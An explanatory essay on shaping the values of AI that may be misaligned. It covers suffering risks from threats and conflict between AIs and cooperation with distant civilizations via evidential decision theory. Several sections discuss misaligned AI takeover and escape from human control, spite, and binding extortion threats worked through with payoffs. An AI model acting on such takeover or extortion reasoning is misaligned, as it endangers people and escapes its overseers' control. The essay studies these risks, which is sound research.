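# Reducing suffering risks and cooperating across the multiverse as two reasons to shape AI that may be misaligned

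## Why it matters what a misaligned AI values

AI alignment is the effort to build AI systems that pursue what their makers intend. A misaligned AI has values that differ greatly from those its makers intended, where "values" covers both its goals and the principles it follows in pursuing them. If a distant species with goals repugnant to humans built an AI that shared those goals, that AI would count as aligned, because the standard is what its own makers intended. Most alignment research aims to prevent misalignment, or at least to prevent what *What is it to solve the alignment problem?* describes as a takeover by AI systems "flagrantly contrary" to the intentions and interests of the people who design and use them.

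Some researchers also want to shape AI, which means influencing its values, dispositions or decision procedure so that the outcome is less bad if alignment fails. Supporters give two main reasons. One is to prevent suffering on an astronomical scale, above all from conflict and threats between powerful AIs. The other comes from evidential cooperation in large worlds (ECL), the idea that people do better by their own values if they also serve the values of very distant agents who reason as they do. In *Plan B*, a talk on training language models to fail less severely, Stastny (2025) mentions both reasons and adds that he is very uncertain which properties people should want in a misaligned AI.

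Lukas Finnveden argues in *Project Ideas* (2024), a series of research proposals from Forethought, that if an AI with the wrong values takes control of most of the resources within reach, what happens next depends a good deal on which wrong values it has. An AI that cares about resources across the universe could leave humanity a small utopia while giving up almost nothing, because the solar system is a negligible fraction of what it could reach and it could probably prevent humans from competing with it easily. It might do this if it cared even slightly about what humans want, or if it traded with another civilization that cares about humans. An AI that wanted to frustrate human wishes would not, and it might spend resources on making things worse.

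How the AI deals with other powerful actors matters too. Humans may still have a chance of defeating a misaligned AI when it first escapes their control, and both sides could then gain from a settlement. Several misaligned AIs might gain power at about the same time, or an AI might one day meet aliens. In each case, an AI that is willing to compromise leaves the others better off, by their own standards, than one that prefers to fight.

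### The three factors

The case for shaping has the same form whichever of the two reasons one starts from:

*value of shaping = probability that alignment fails × probability that the influence lasts, given that failure × difference it then makes to the value of the outcome*

Suppose, purely for illustration, that a future with aligned AI is worth 100 points and a future under an ordinary misaligned AI is worth 0. Alignment fails with probability 20%. If it fails, there is a 5% chance that the AI still has the disposition its developers tried to give it, which raises the value of the outcome from 0 to 5 points. Shaping is then worth 0.20 × 0.05 × 5 = 0.05 points. Cutting the probability of failure from 20% to 19% would be worth 0.01 × 100 = 1 point, twenty times as much.

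An attempt to shape an AI's values can be much less likely to work given that alignment fails than it is overall. Imagine 100 possible futures, 80 in which alignment succeeds and 20 in which it fails. Developers try to train a disposition into their AI, and it takes hold in 75 of the 80 successes but in only 1 of the 20 failures. The overall success rate is 76%, but the formula needs the rate among the failures, which is 1 in 20. Forethought's *How important is the model spec if alignment fails?*, a set of research notes on the documents in which developers describe how a model should behave, gives a reason to expect such a gap. If alignment has failed, the developers were probably wrong about something important in how a model acquires its values, so they should have less trust in their other attempts to influence those values.

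Developers who fail to align an AI might still be able to influence its values because, Finnveden argues, some properties may be much harder to produce than others. Corrigibility, an AI's willingness to let people correct it or shut it down, might be an unnatural property that training rarely yields. An absence of spite, or some wish for humans to do well, need not be equally hard to produce. The Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR), an organization that works on worst-case risks from advanced AI, makes a similar argument about suffering risks. According to its *Beginner's guide to reducing s-risks*, coarse steering of an AI's preferences may be enough to avoid the worst outcomes, while reducing the probability of misalignment close to zero is very difficult. These are arguments about what is plausible, and only experiments can provide a numerical estimate of the second factor.

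The formula also treats the probability of failure as fixed, but a disposition that makes a misaligned AI less harmful could make misalignment or takeover more likely. In the example, raising the probability of failure by a tenth of a percentage point would lose 0.001 × 100 = 0.1 points, twice what shaping gains. One real case, from Forethought's notes, is an AI that cares about very large stakes, which may be a better ruler of the future but also has more to gain from seizing power. The difference in value can also be negative if developers pick the wrong disposition.

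Nobody in this debate proposes shaping as a substitute for alignment. Finnveden expects all the schemes he lists to be "significantly worse" than successfully building aligned, corrigible AI. The case for working on them is that they might still help if everything else has gone wrong.

### Suffering risks

An s-risk is a risk of suffering on a cosmically significant scale. CLR's guide compares this to factory farming, which has plausibly caused a large share of all the suffering in Earth's history. By 2020, farmers were killing about 70 billion land animals a year for meat. The suffering in an s-risk would be far greater, because a civilization that spreads through space could contain vastly more minds than Earth does, some of them perhaps digital. The suffering might be a side effect of something else, an agent might cause it on purpose, or it might arise in nature.

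CLR regards alignment as neither sufficient nor necessary to avoid s-risks, because a misaligned AI need not cause suffering on this scale, and an aligned AI might if the people it obeys are cruel or care too little about digital minds. CLR accepts, though, that alignment would remove some of the causes of s-risks.

How much shaping can achieve here depends on how much worse the worst futures are than ordinary bad ones. CLR argues for concentrating on the worst futures on the grounds that moving from a worst case to a typical case would prevent many times more suffering than moving from a typical case to one with no suffering. CLR's guide also gives reasons for doubt, since there is no direct evidence of suffering on such a scale and most intelligent agents would have reason to use their resources for other things. According to the guide, the worst s-risks seem much less likely than human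 extinction.

How much weight someone gives to these risks depends partly on her values. Values are downside-focused if, given the facts, they make preventing very bad futures the priority, and upside-focused if they make creating very good ones the priority. Because both definitions depend on the facts, a person who thinks that happiness and suffering matter equally could fall on either side, depending on how likely she thinks very good and very bad futures are and which she thinks people can influence more.

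The example from above shows how much the value of shaping depends on how bad someone considers an s-risk outcome. Suppose that a misaligned AI has a 1% chance of causing such an outcome and that shaping would halve it. A person with strongly downside-focused values might rate the outcome at −10,000 points. The difference in value is 0.005 × 10,000 = 50, so shaping is worth 0.20 × 0.05 × 50 = 0.5 points. Somebody who agrees on every probability but rates the outcome at −100, as bad as an aligned future is good, gets a difference of 0.5 and a value of 0.005 points, a hundredth as much.

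### The prisoner's dilemma against a near-copy

The second reason for shaping starts from a puzzle about decisions. Anna and another player play a prisoner's dilemma for money. They sit in separate rooms, and each chooses whether to cooperate or defect without learning what the other does.

| | Other player cooperates | Other player defects |
|---|---|---|
| Anna cooperates | Anna $3, other $3 | Anna $0, other $5 |
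| Anna defects | Anna $5, other $0 | Anna $1, other $1 |

The other player is a near-copy of Anna, with the same memories and habits of thought. The two differ only in some detail irrelevant to the game.

Causal decision theory (CDT) ranks acts by what they cause. Nothing Anna does in her room affects the other room, so under CDT she should treat the chance that her near-copy cooperates as a fixed number, *q*. Cooperating brings her 3*q* dollars on average, and defecting brings 5*q* + (1 − *q*), which is 4*q* + 1. Defecting brings *q* + 1 dollars more whatever *q* is, so an agent who follows CDT defects.

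Evidential decision theory (EDT) ranks acts by what one should expect on learning that one has done them. If Anna learns that she has cooperated, she should expect that someone who thinks just as she does has probably cooperated too. If she puts the chance that their choices match at 95%, whichever way she chooses, she expects 0.95 × $3 = $2.85 from cooperating and 0.95 × $1 + 0.05 × $5 = $1.20 from defecting. If she follows EDT, she therefore cooperates, and with these payoffs she does so whenever the chance of a match is above 5/7, or about 71%. Against a stranger whose choice has no connection with hers, she defects. Researchers use the term acausal influence for the degree to which one agent's choice is evidence about another's without causing it.

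A defender of CDT will object that Anna's cooperation does nothing to the other room and only changes what she expects to find there. Center on Long-Term Risk's *Commenting on MSR, Part 1* replies that the same objection would apply to ordinary actions. In a universe that runs by laws, a person who flips a light switch does not change what was going to happen either; she acts in the way that best shifts her predictions toward her goals. The defender can answer that flipping the switch at least causes the light to go on, but decision theorists still disagree about whether that difference matters.

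### Evidential cooperation in large worlds

Oesterheld (2017) extended this reasoning from two rooms to the whole universe in *Multiverse-wide Cooperation via Correlated Decision Making*, calling the idea multiverse-wide superrationality (MSR). It is now usually called evidential cooperation in large worlds (ECL). There may be agents far beyond any possible contact with Earth who reason about decisions much as some people here do but want different things. If a person on Earth benefits these agents' values when she can do so at little sacrifice to her own, her choice is evidence that agents like her elsewhere also benefit values other than their own, including hers. She need not help the same agents who help her, as long as each agent helps where it can do the most good. ECL requires a very large universe, because agents similar enough to count may be extremely rare, and only a vast number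 of worlds makes it likely that many exist. It also requires universe-wide values, which Finnveden's *Implications of ECL* defines roughly as values under which a large enough effect on places that no signal from here can reach would make up most of what mattered in a person's choices. Someone who cares about suffering or happiness wherever it occurs may therefore gain a great deal from ECL, while someone who cares only about her own family gains nothing. Even an agent who accepts EDT and has universe-wide values may doubt the conclusion, since her choices may be evidence mainly about agents who already share her values. DiGiovanni (2025) develops this objection in *Why Evidential Cooperation in Large Worlds might not be action-guiding*.

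ECL is relevant to AI because a powerful AI may have far more opportunity than people do today to benefit or harm distant civilizations. A misaligned AI might meet some of them in space. It might also infer that others exist and, without contacting them, take their wishes into account. People who accept ECL therefore have a reason to want even a misaligned AI to treat other civilizations well.

### What each reason puts into the formula

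For any given disposition, the first two factors are the same for both reasons. The probability that alignment fails does not depend on why someone worries about failure, and whether a trained disposition lasts does not depend on what its developers hoped to gain from it. Only the difference in value depends on the reason. It is measured by the suffering the disposition prevents when the aim is to reduce suffering risks, and by the benefits to the values of distant agents when the aim is to cooperate across the multiverse.

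Forethought's notes on model specs include both reasons. They favor dispositions that would make costly conflict with humans or other AIs less likely if a misaligned AI took over. They also suggest making an AI more likely to engage in evidential cooperation in large worlds (ECL), either because cooperating with distant civilizations might lead it to treat humans well or because people want to give those civilizations a good trading partner.

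Some people care somewhat about distant civilizations even without ECL, because they expect to share some values with them. For these people, ECL gives more weight to a difference they already count. In *How ECL changes the value of interventions that broadly benefit distant civilizations*, Finnveden guesses that it makes efforts to improve a misaligned AI's behavior toward such civilizations 1.5 to 10 times as important. He calls some of the inputs "pretty wild guesses", so the range is little more than an order-of-magnitude estimate. In the running example, suppose that the 5-point difference consisted entirely of benefits to distant civilizations, and that ECL made them count four times as much. The difference would rise to 20 points and the value of shaping from 0.05 to 0.2 points, with both probabilities unchanged.

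ECL could also make an AI takeover look slightly less bad, since the AI would be realizing values that some distant agents may share. Finnveden considers this effect minor and thinks it is unlikely to reduce the value of preventing misalignment by more than half. Humans and AIs may be too different for the choices of one to be evidence about the choices of the other, and a misaligned AI might have no universe-wide values or no sympathy for ECL.

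Someone who accepts both reasons can add the two differences before multiplying if the disposition serves both ends. If it benefits distant agents but makes conflict between AIs more likely, she has to subtract the expected suffering before multiplying, and the result may be negative.

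## How conflict and threats between AIs could cause astronomical suffering

People who want the future to contain less suffering can aim for a very good future or try to avoid the worst ones. Gloor (2016), in *Suffering-focused AI safety*, argued that avoiding the worst futures is probably easier, because a utopia needs many things to go right at once. The right group has to build the first AI that can dominate its rivals, and has to work out which values to give it and how. The group may also have to choose the right decision theory for the AI and protect it against failures that are hard to foresee. If each of these four conditions had an independent 70% chance of holding, all four would hold only 24% of the time. By contrast, a terrible future may depend on a single cause, such as an AI that wants revenge, and removing that cause would prevent it.

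In an overview of its research, CLR accepts that preventing catastrophic conflict between AIs that are otherwise misaligned may be harder than preventing the misalignment. Once alignment has failed, the AIs' makers may have lost the influence they would need to remove the cause of the conflict.

### Gloor's three types and his fail-safe proposal

Gloor sorted AI outcomes with a great deal of suffering by how much control the makers had over their AI. In what he called "controlled AI gone bad", the makers get the AI they wanted, but they wanted the wrong thing. Religious fundamentalists might build an AI to punish sinners. Makers with more liberal views might give every living human a planet or a galaxy to rule without restrictions, and some of those humans would be sadists. An AI that maximizes happiness might also tolerate a lot of suffering along the way, if preventing it would use resources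 that could create more happiness. Gloor guessed that such an AI could avoid most of this suffering by giving up at most about 15% of the happiness.

In a near miss, an AI's makers care about sentient beings and almost succeed in making the AI care about them too. The AI might then fill the universe with creatures living in conditions that count as good under its goal but are miserable. A minor error can completely reverse a goal. CLR cites a case in which OpenAI tried to train a language model to avoid outputs that people rated poorly, but a bug made the model produce as many as it could.

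Gloor's remaining type is uncontrolled AI, which corresponds to misaligned AI. Its goals probably have nothing to do with sentient beings, so any suffering would be a side effect. The AI might need vast numbers of worker programs, some of which could be capable of suffering. To learn what aliens are likely to want, it might run simulations of evolution detailed enough to contain sentient animals. It might also meet other AIs in space and fight them over resources.

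Gloor proposed several "fail-safe" measures, which aim to make a loss of control less harmful. Researchers could first solve the problems behind the worst near misses, so that further progress in alignment does not turn a harmless failure into a terrible one. They could also focus safety work on whichever way of building AI would produce the most suffering if control failed. In case control fails anyway, he suggested "graceful fails". One is a backup goal, simpler and less ambitious than the main one, which takes over if the main goal fails certain safety tests. Another is a dummy goal for early experiments that is easy to program, interesting enough to use in research, and fairly harmless if the AI unexpectedly becomes very powerful.

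Gloor saw difficulties with both proposals. People with different values would have to agree on the safety tests, the backup would have to take over at the right moment, and a project that paid little attention to safety would have to be persuaded to care about these measures. Another difficulty is that both proposals assume developers write an AI's goals. Developers of large language models train a model and then study how it behaves, so they have no separate component in which to store a backup goal. They can still try to influence what kind of failure occurs, which is the idea behind shaping.

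### Why deliberate harm became the main concern

War between AIs is only one of the side effects Gloor lists. CLR later came to believe that several agential s-risks, in which agents cause suffering deliberately, are among the largest s-risks in expectation (the amount of suffering multiplied by its probability).

One reason to give deliberate harm such weight is that suffering caused as a side effect has natural limits. Gloor noticed that in his scenarios with uncontrolled AI, the suffering is never mainly in the things the AI is trying to produce. An AI that simulates evolution for information has no reason to create more suffering than the simulation requires, and it would switch to a painless method that was equally informative and took no more resources. But an agent that wants to hurt someone has a reason to create as much suffering as its resources allow. Deliberate harm could therefore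 cause much more suffering with the same resources, even if it is less likely.

Agents might cause such harm for several reasons. CLR points out that malevolent traits such as sadism and psychopathy tend to occur with a talent for manipulation, so people who enjoy cruelty may be unusually good at gaining power. Many ordinary people also think that wrongdoers deserve to suffer beyond what deterrence requires, and a dictator with advanced technology could act on that belief for a very long time. An AI might acquire a taste for harm in training or through a near miss. Finally, an AI that does not value suffering at all might create it as a tactic in a conflict, so the argument does not depend on cruelty.

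CLR also focuses on conflict because it doubts that alignment is a good remedy for s-risks. An aligned AI might obey cruel people, and CLR thinks that alignment work could also make near misses more common and help to create AIs that spread sentient life without protecting it from misery. CLR therefore thinks that alignment work is unlikely to reduce s-risks in all plausible circumstances, and that work on cooperation between AIs is arguably more robust.

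### A threat from start to finish

Suppose one AI, the target, controls a hundred galaxies and cares about suffering because its makers did. Another AI, the threatener, wants ten of those galaxies and does not care about suffering.

To make its threat credible, the threatener commits to it before demanding the galaxies. It might build a machine that it cannot switch off, which will create billions of suffering minds unless the target hands over the galaxies by a deadline. It then shows the target how the machine works and makes its demand. Without this commitment, carrying out the threat after the target refused would use resources and gain the threatener nothing, so a target that understood this would ignore the threat.

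If the target gives in, the machine does nothing. But a target that gives in once can expect more demands, from this threatener and others, so it may have committed in advance to refuse every threat. If the target can't go back on that commitment and the threatener can't stop the machine, the suffering begins when the deadline passes, even though neither AI wanted it.

Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* describes a smaller version of the same problem. Bob cares a lot about animal mistreatment and Alice does not, so Alice threatens to mistreat many animals unless Bob gives her resources. Whatever Bob does, he will probably think the world is worse than it would have been without Alice. Forethought also expects that superintelligence could make iron-clad contracts possible, which would help agents who want to trade but do not trust one another. However, the same technology could also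 let an AI bind itself to carry out a threat.

A threatener has a reason to create suffering only if its target cares about suffering. If one AI wanted paperclips and another wanted staples, each would threaten to destroy what the other valued. Their war might cause suffering as a side effect, but neither would cause it deliberately. An s-risk from threats therefore requires a target that cares about suffering and has something worth extorting, such as humans who still hold power, an aligned AI, or a compassionate alien civilization. If misaligned AIs have already displaced all such targets, this kind of s-risk could arise only if they later met a compassionate alien civilization.

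The table below shows illustrative payoffs for the galaxy example. The threatener gains 10 points if it gets the galaxies and loses 2 if it carries out its threat. The target loses 10 points if it hands over the galaxies and 100 if the suffering occurs.

| | Target gives in to threats | Target refuses all threats |
|---|---|---|
| Threatener makes a binding threat | threatener 10, target −10 | threatener −2, target −100 |
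| Threatener makes no threat | threatener 0, target 0 | threatener 0, target 0 |

If the threatener knew the target would refuse, it would make no threat, because 0 is better than −2. If the target knew a binding threat was coming whatever it did, it would give in, because −10 is better than −100. Each therefore gains by committing first and making sure the other finds out. The threat may end up being carried out if they commit at about the same time, or if one of them does not see or believe the other's commitment.

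Making the threat and refusing to give in can both be reasonable, given what each AI believes. A threatener that puts the chance of surrender at 20% expects to gain 0.2 × 10 − 0.8 × 2 = 0.4 points by making the threat. With these payoffs, the threat is worth making whenever that chance is above one in six. The target might believe it has a 90% chance of being threatened if its policy is to give in and a 5% chance if its policy is to refuse. It then expects to lose 0.9 × 10 = 9 points by giving in and 0.05 × 100 = 5 by refusing, so it refuses. If the threat comes anyway, both get their worst outcome in the table.

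### Four causes of conflict

*When would AGIs engage in conflict?* (Clifton, Martin and DiGiovanni, 2022) calls an outcome like this costly conflict, meaning that there is another outcome everyone involved would have preferred. The paper is about artificial general intelligence (AGI), which is AI with broadly human abilities or better. It distinguishes four causes of costly conflict between intelligent agents: private information, inability to commit, miscoordination and preferences that favor conflict.

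A dispute between two AIs, Red and Blue, over a hundred new galaxies shows how private information can lead to war. A war would cost each side the equivalent of 10 galaxies. If both have an even chance of winning, each expects 50 − 10 = 40 galaxies from fighting, so both would prefer any division that gives each side more than 40. Suppose that Red has a secret weapon that raises its chance of winning to 80%. Red then expects 70 galaxies from war and will not accept less. Blue doesn't know about the weapon, so it still expects 40 and will not give up more than 60. They fight, although a division of 80 to 20 would have left both better off. Claiming to have a weapon would not help Red, because a weak AI would make the same claim, and revealing how the weapon works might let Blue build a defense.

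One agent may also misread another's actions and punish it for an attack that never took place. CLR lists this related danger separately and gives the example of the false alarm about a nuclear launch that the Soviet officer Stanislav Petrov faced in 1983.

Two sides may go to war because they cannot commit to a deal, even when neither has a secret. Suppose that Red and Blue are equally strong today, but both know that Red will soon be strong enough to win a war with probability 90%. After that, Blue could expect only 10 − 10 = 0 galaxies from fighting, and Red could demand almost everything. Blue therefore prefers to attack now, while war still brings it 40. If Red could bind itself to leave Blue 45 galaxies forever and keep 55, both would do better than by fighting today. Without a way to bind itself, Red cannot make that offer credible.

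*Will AI and Humanity Go to War?* applies the same bargaining theory to conflict between AIs and humans and concludes that information and commitment problems are especially likely there. Humans find it hard to measure an AI's capabilities or interpret its workings, and AIs and humans may analyze the same information differently. A shift in power between them could make a credible bargain difficult, as with Red and Blue. Even a very capable AI would face these obstacles, because humans must be able to check its claims.

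Miscoordination occurs when agents could settle on several acceptable outcomes and each holds out for a different one. In the table, the threatener prefers that the target surrender, while the target prefers that no threat be made. Both can understand the payoffs correctly and still end up in conflict if each expects the other to yield. This can also happen without threats, as when one AI insists on an equal division because it considers that fair, while another insists on dividing by population.

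Stastny and colleagues produced a small-scale version of this in an experiment that CLR describes. They trained agents on two simple games using LOLA, an algorithm in which each agent takes account of how the other learns. They then paired agents from separate training runs, which stand in for AIs from different developers. These agents cooperated in the repeated prisoner's dilemma, where there is one obvious way to do so. In the other game, Bach or Stravinsky, two people want to go to a concert together but prefer different composers. Here the agents often reached results that were worse for both than others available to them. The experiment shows that agents that cooperate in one kind of game may fail to do so in another, but the games were tiny and the agents could not discuss their disagreement, as advanced AIs presumably could.

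An AI might also want conflict. Suppose that the threatener in the table is spiteful and gains 0.15 points for every point the target loses. If the target refuses, the threatener now gets −2 + 15 = 13 points, and if the target gives in, it gets 10 + 1.5 = 11.5. Refusal is then the threatener's best outcome in the table. Even with much weaker spite, as long as the AI gains more than 0.02 points for each point the target loses, it benefits from carrying out the threat and no longer needs an unstoppable machine to make the threat believable.

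Spite could arise in AIs for the same reasons as in humans. CLR mentions evolutionary theories that wanting to harm others helps people punish them, shows a willingness to accept losses in a dispute, improves one's relative position or benefits one's group. Training many AIs to compete with one another may create similar pressures. CLR treats it as an open question how an AI could come to want the specific kind of harm that leads to vast losses of welfare.

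### Whether greater intelligence would prevent conflict

A common reply is that war wastes resources, so sufficiently rational agents would agree on each side's chance of winning and divide what is in dispute accordingly. In the case of Red's secret weapon, two AIs that could inspect each other's code and arsenals would agree to a split of about 80 to 20 without fighting.

Clifton and colleagues accept that this might work against the first two causes if the AIs are good enough at disclosing information and making credible commitments. Di Giovanni and Clifton support this with a formal result in *Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure*, which studies agents that can read one another's programs. Each agent can promise to reveal its secrets only to a counterpart that would reveal its own and then cooperate. With such promises, there is always an equilibrium (a set of strategies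 from which no agent gains by departing alone) without waste, even when the agents start with private information. The result does not guarantee that the agents will reach that equilibrium rather than a wasteful one, or that an AI can be sure its counterpart is running the program it inspected.

An AI could also be intelligent enough to start a catastrophic war before it can make a reliable treaty. Clifton and colleagues note that when several AIs are gaining power at once, an AI may take a risk by adopting technologies that would make it easier to cooperate with. They also see basic computational obstacles to credible commitment and disclosure.

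Better disclosure and commitment do not by themselves prevent miscoordination, and can make it worse. In the galaxy example, an AI that can bind itself has a reason to do so early, before it learns that its opponent has done the same. CLR calls this the problem of commitment races. An AI that sees this danger could wait, but waiting lets a rival commit first. Intelligence also may not remove spite, since an AI that wants others to suffer would use its intelligence to make them suffer.

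CLR also gives reasons not to leave these problems to later, more capable systems. Alignment may fail before humans have aligned superhuman assistants, competition may leave little time for reflection, and even aligned early systems would have to bargain with one another over the design of their successors. CLR agrees that humans with such assistants would be better placed to solve the problems, and that highly intelligent agents will often find ways to cooperate. But it adds that aligned AIs could fight because of private information, broken trust or incompatible commitments, just as misaligned ones could. Of the causes of conflict, CLR links misalignment most directly to a lack of interest in peaceful agreements or a wish to harm, which makes this cause the most relevant to shaping.

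### How likely such conflict is

There seems to be no published numerical estimate of this risk. One contributor replying to the Effective Altruism Forum question *Are there cause priortizations estimates for s-risks?* knew of no public figures, and added that researchers at CLR regard conflict between AGIs as the most concerning s-risk. CLR's overview argues that intelligence may not be enough to avoid conflict, but acknowledges that "some very smart people disagree". It then assumes that the chance of conflict is high enough to matter, without completing the argument.

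Verbal judgments of the probability of s-risks differ sharply. Sotala and Gloor (2017), in *Superintelligence as a Cause or Cure for Risks of Astronomical Suffering*, argue that s-risks are about as severe and as probable as extinction risks. In its introduction *S-risks*, the career advice organization 80,000 Hours guesses that outcomes worse than extinction are very unlikely, and much less likely than extinction.

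Much of this disagreement may come from definitions. Sotala and Gloor count any outcome with vastly more severe suffering than Earth has ever contained, even if most of the population is happy. They cite an estimate that a single star could support 10²⁵ minds. If only one in a million of those were miserable, there would be 10¹⁹ miserable minds, and the outcome would qualify. They use separate terms for futures in which unhappy lives outnumber happy ones at some point and for futures in which they do so over all of history. 80,000 Hours also thinks it quite possible that a large future would contain far more suffering than the past, but its low estimate applies only to futures worse than extinction.

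Neither judgment is specifically about threats between AIs. An estimate for these would multiply several uncertain probabilities. Suppose, for illustration, that a misaligned AI has a 50% chance of facing a powerful agent that cares about suffering, a 20% chance of then threatening that agent on a vast scale, and a 10% chance of then being refused and carrying out the threat. The result is 0.5 × 0.2 × 0.1 = 1%, the figure in the earlier example of a person with strongly downside-focused values. If the last two probabilities were each ten times lower, the result would be 0.01%, and the value of shaping in that example would fall from 0.5 points to 0.005. The available evidence does not rule out either set of numbers.

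The evidence is unlikely to improve quickly. 80,000 Hours estimates that fewer than 50 people work explicitly on s-risks. Forethought says there is very little public writing on threats, partly because learning about the subject can make threats more likely and researchers are reluctant to spread their findings. It also says it has not studied the issue closely. CLR's high ranking of these risks may therefore rest partly on work that outsiders cannot check.

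### Whether the argument needs suffering-focused ethics

On a suffering-focused view, preventing suffering matters much more than creating happiness or other goods. CLR thinks reducing conflict is more clearly important on downside-focused views than on others, but could be very valuable even to someone who gives no special weight to suffering. A war between AIs might kill everyone, make other catastrophes more likely, or waste so many resources that civilization falls far short of what it could have achieved.

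Threats can also ruin a future by more ordinary standards. Suppose that 99% of all resources go into good lives and 1% into carrying out threats. Someone who thinks that resources spent on threats do as much harm as the same amount spent on good lives does good would put the total at 99 − 1 = 98 points out of 100. For someone who thinks the harm is a hundred times greater, the total is 99 − 100 = −1, so an empty universe would have been slightly better. She could think so without holding a special moral theory, because extreme suffering might take far fewer resources to produce than anything good enough to outweigh it. If 40% of resources went into carrying out threats, even the person who weighs good and harm equally would get only 60 − 40 = 20 points.

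Forethought argues that most of the moral views it considers are sensitive to threats that somebody carries out, and that people should try hard to prevent such threats, even at some sacrifice. Its shorter essay *Will morally motivated actors steer us towards a near-best future?* warns that unprevented threats could leave the future "worse than nothing". These conclusions depend on what share of the future's resources would go into threats, and Forethought has no estimate of that share.

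Moral views do change the priority of this work compared with preventing extinction. According to Sotala and Gloor, a classical utilitarian regards 10²⁰ happy lives as exactly as good as 10²⁰ miserable lives are bad, and might accept a great deal of suffering if it brought even more happiness. If she thinks a misaligned AI is far more likely to kill everyone than to torture anyone, she has good reason to work on alignment first. Someone who believes that no amount of happiness can make up for torture would work on preventing the worst s-risks first, even if she agreed with the utilitarian about every probability.

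Some also argue that people who are unsure of their moral views should prioritize survival, because the survivors could later work out what matters. CLR answers that in an s-risk outcome, humans would probably also have lost control of the future, so nobody could act on better moral views. Where reducing extinction risk would increase s-risk, or vice versa, Sotala and Gloor recommend looking for measures that reduce one without increasing the other, so that people with different values can support them together.

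## How cooperation with distant civilizations gives a reason to shape AI

People with different values can agree to support the same measures when they share a planet and can talk to one another. ECL extends this kind of compromise to agents who will never meet. Oesterheld starts with a game by the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter, who sends the same letter to 20 people and asks each to reply with C or D without consulting the others. Replying C gives each of the other 19 players $2, while replying D gives the player herself $5. Each player therefore earns $5 more by choosing D, whatever the others do. But each gets $38 (19 × $2) if everyone chooses C, and only $5 if everyone chooses D.

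Hofstadter adds in the letter that he picked the players because they think alike about unusual problems like this one. Under EDT, a player should then treat her own choice as evidence about what the others will choose. Choosing C is better for her if it raises each other player's chance of choosing C by more than 5/38, or about 13 percentage points.

People on Earth rarely have that much acausal influence on one another, and they usually have better evidence about what others will do. In a very large universe, a much smaller influence is enough. If a person's choice to cooperate makes each of a billion agents one percentage point more likely to cooperate, she can expect ten million more of them to do so. Oesterheld compares this to drawing balls from a box in which one in a thousand is blue. Any one draw will probably fail, but someone who draws many thousands of times will almost certainly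 get some blue balls, so she is not betting on a tiny chance of an enormous payoff. The comparison holds only if the agents' decisions are mostly independent of one another. It does not address the doubt that acausal influence might be an illusion everywhere, since that applies to all the agents at once.

Agents gain from cooperating when each can advance the others' values with less effort than her own. Suppose a woman cares only about reducing suffering and lives in a world where little suffering remains. The same effort could produce 1 unit of value for her or 100 units for agents who want art, science and happy lives. Elsewhere, an agent who cares only about art has almost run out of ways to make her world more interesting, but people there still suffer in wars and animals are miserable, and she could help them with little effort. If the two agents reason alike, each can take her own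 choice to help the other as evidence that the other is helping her too.

Oesterheld works out how much weight an agent should give to strangers' values in the simplest case. There are *n* agents who all make the same choice and don't care about one another's values. Each can create *B* units for her own values, or *S* units for the values of each of *k* agents picked at random. If all help themselves, each gets *B* units. If all help others, each agent has a *k*/*n* chance of receiving help from any given helper, so she can expect *n* × (*k*/*n*) × *S* = *kS* units. She should therefore help others whenever *kS* is greater than *B*. With one beneficiary (*k* = 1), for example, she should give up 2 units for her own values to create 3 for a stranger's, so she gives her own values no priority.

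Real agents face different choices and have different resources, so it is less clear what one agent's generosity is evidence for. Oesterheld proposes that cooperating agents all pursue the same compromise goal, a weighted sum of what each wants, with weights that let everyone gain equally from cooperating. Nobody on Earth knows enough about distant agents to write down such a goal, but Oesterheld thinks future AIs may be able to get much closer.

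### Oesterheld's proposals for AI

An AI aligned with human values would be good for distant agents to the extent that they share those values. Oesterheld describes a civilization of billions of happy, law-abiding, artistic aliens who enslave or kill trillions of less intelligent creatures every year. He suspects that many people who care about distant aliens would think badly of this civilization. Distant agents might think the same of a human civilization that kept mistreating animals, even if its AI did exactly what humans wanted.

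One remedy would be to give an AI the compromise goal directly. Its makers would specify how to identify the cooperating agents and combine their values, without having to know what those values are. Other proposals similarly specify how to work out what humans want. Oesterheld doubts that most people would accept this remedy, and if ECL turned out to be wrong, the AI would serve aliens' values and gain nothing in return. He prefers to make sure the AI uses the right decision theory, so that it can work out for itself whether and how to cooperate. It could then correct its makers' mistakes and stop cooperating if it discovered that there was nobody to cooperate with.

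An AI's original values would still matter under this compromise, because its terms depend on what each participant originally wanted. Without cooperation, a civilization determines the values of one AI. If *m* equally powerful civilizations cooperate, each determines a 1/*m* share of what *m* AIs pursue, which is the same total influence. Any gains from trade are additional.

Oesterheld also suggests giving the AI backup values that make compromise easy in case alignment fails, since an AI with strange goals might still trade with other civilizations. He sees a reason, too, to pursue the fail-safe measures Gloor had proposed a year earlier. Agents disagree about which futures to create, but almost all dislike war, suffering and extinction, so preventing terrible outcomes benefits many value systems at once. Oesterheld still thought these measures were unlikely to be a top priority, because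 researchers had found it difficult to do concrete work on them.

Finnveden uses hypothetical numbers to show how to calculate how much such agreement could matter. Suppose that ten times as many distant agents share a person's view of suffering as share her view of a good future, but that her choices are on average half as strong as evidence about what the first group does as they are about the second. ECL would then multiply the value of work against suffering, relative to work on her good future, by 10 × ½ = 5.

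A similar calculation appears in Forethought's *Moral public goods are a big deal*, where each of a million people owns a distant galaxy. Each can fill it with simulations of herself or with something that everyone values, such as flourishing civilizations. Everyone values her own simulations a thousand times as much as the shared good and cares almost nothing for others' simulations. Each person gets 1,000 units of value if all choose simulations and 1,000,000 if all choose the shared good. A person who switches to the shared good alone loses 999 units, but under EDT she should switch if doing so makes each of the others at least 0.1 percentage points more likely to switch. People in one society could instead sign a contract to fund the shared good, but distant civilizations cannot. Forethought tentatively concludes that the argument favors encouraging ECL.

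### Three ways in which shaping could help

In 2023, six years after Oesterheld's paper, Finnveden examined in more detail what ECL implies for misaligned AI. Influencing such an AI could be beneficial in three ways, which depend on different assumptions.

Shaping the AI might lead it to treat alien civilizations better, whether it meets them in space or only infers that they exist. Finnveden suggests keeping spite and an unwillingness to compromise out of the AI's values, and preventing bad early decisions, such as rash commitments. He emphasizes early decisions because people today can influence them more easily than later ones.

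People who try to cooperate with distant civilizations do not need to know what any particular alien species wants. They can rely on broad guesses, such as that most agents prefer more space to less and cooperative neighbors to hostile ones. In *Cooperating with aliens and AGIs*, Chi Nguyen and Will Aldred suggest making AI cooperative toward other value systems whether or not it is aligned, and they regard this as the main practical implication of ECL.

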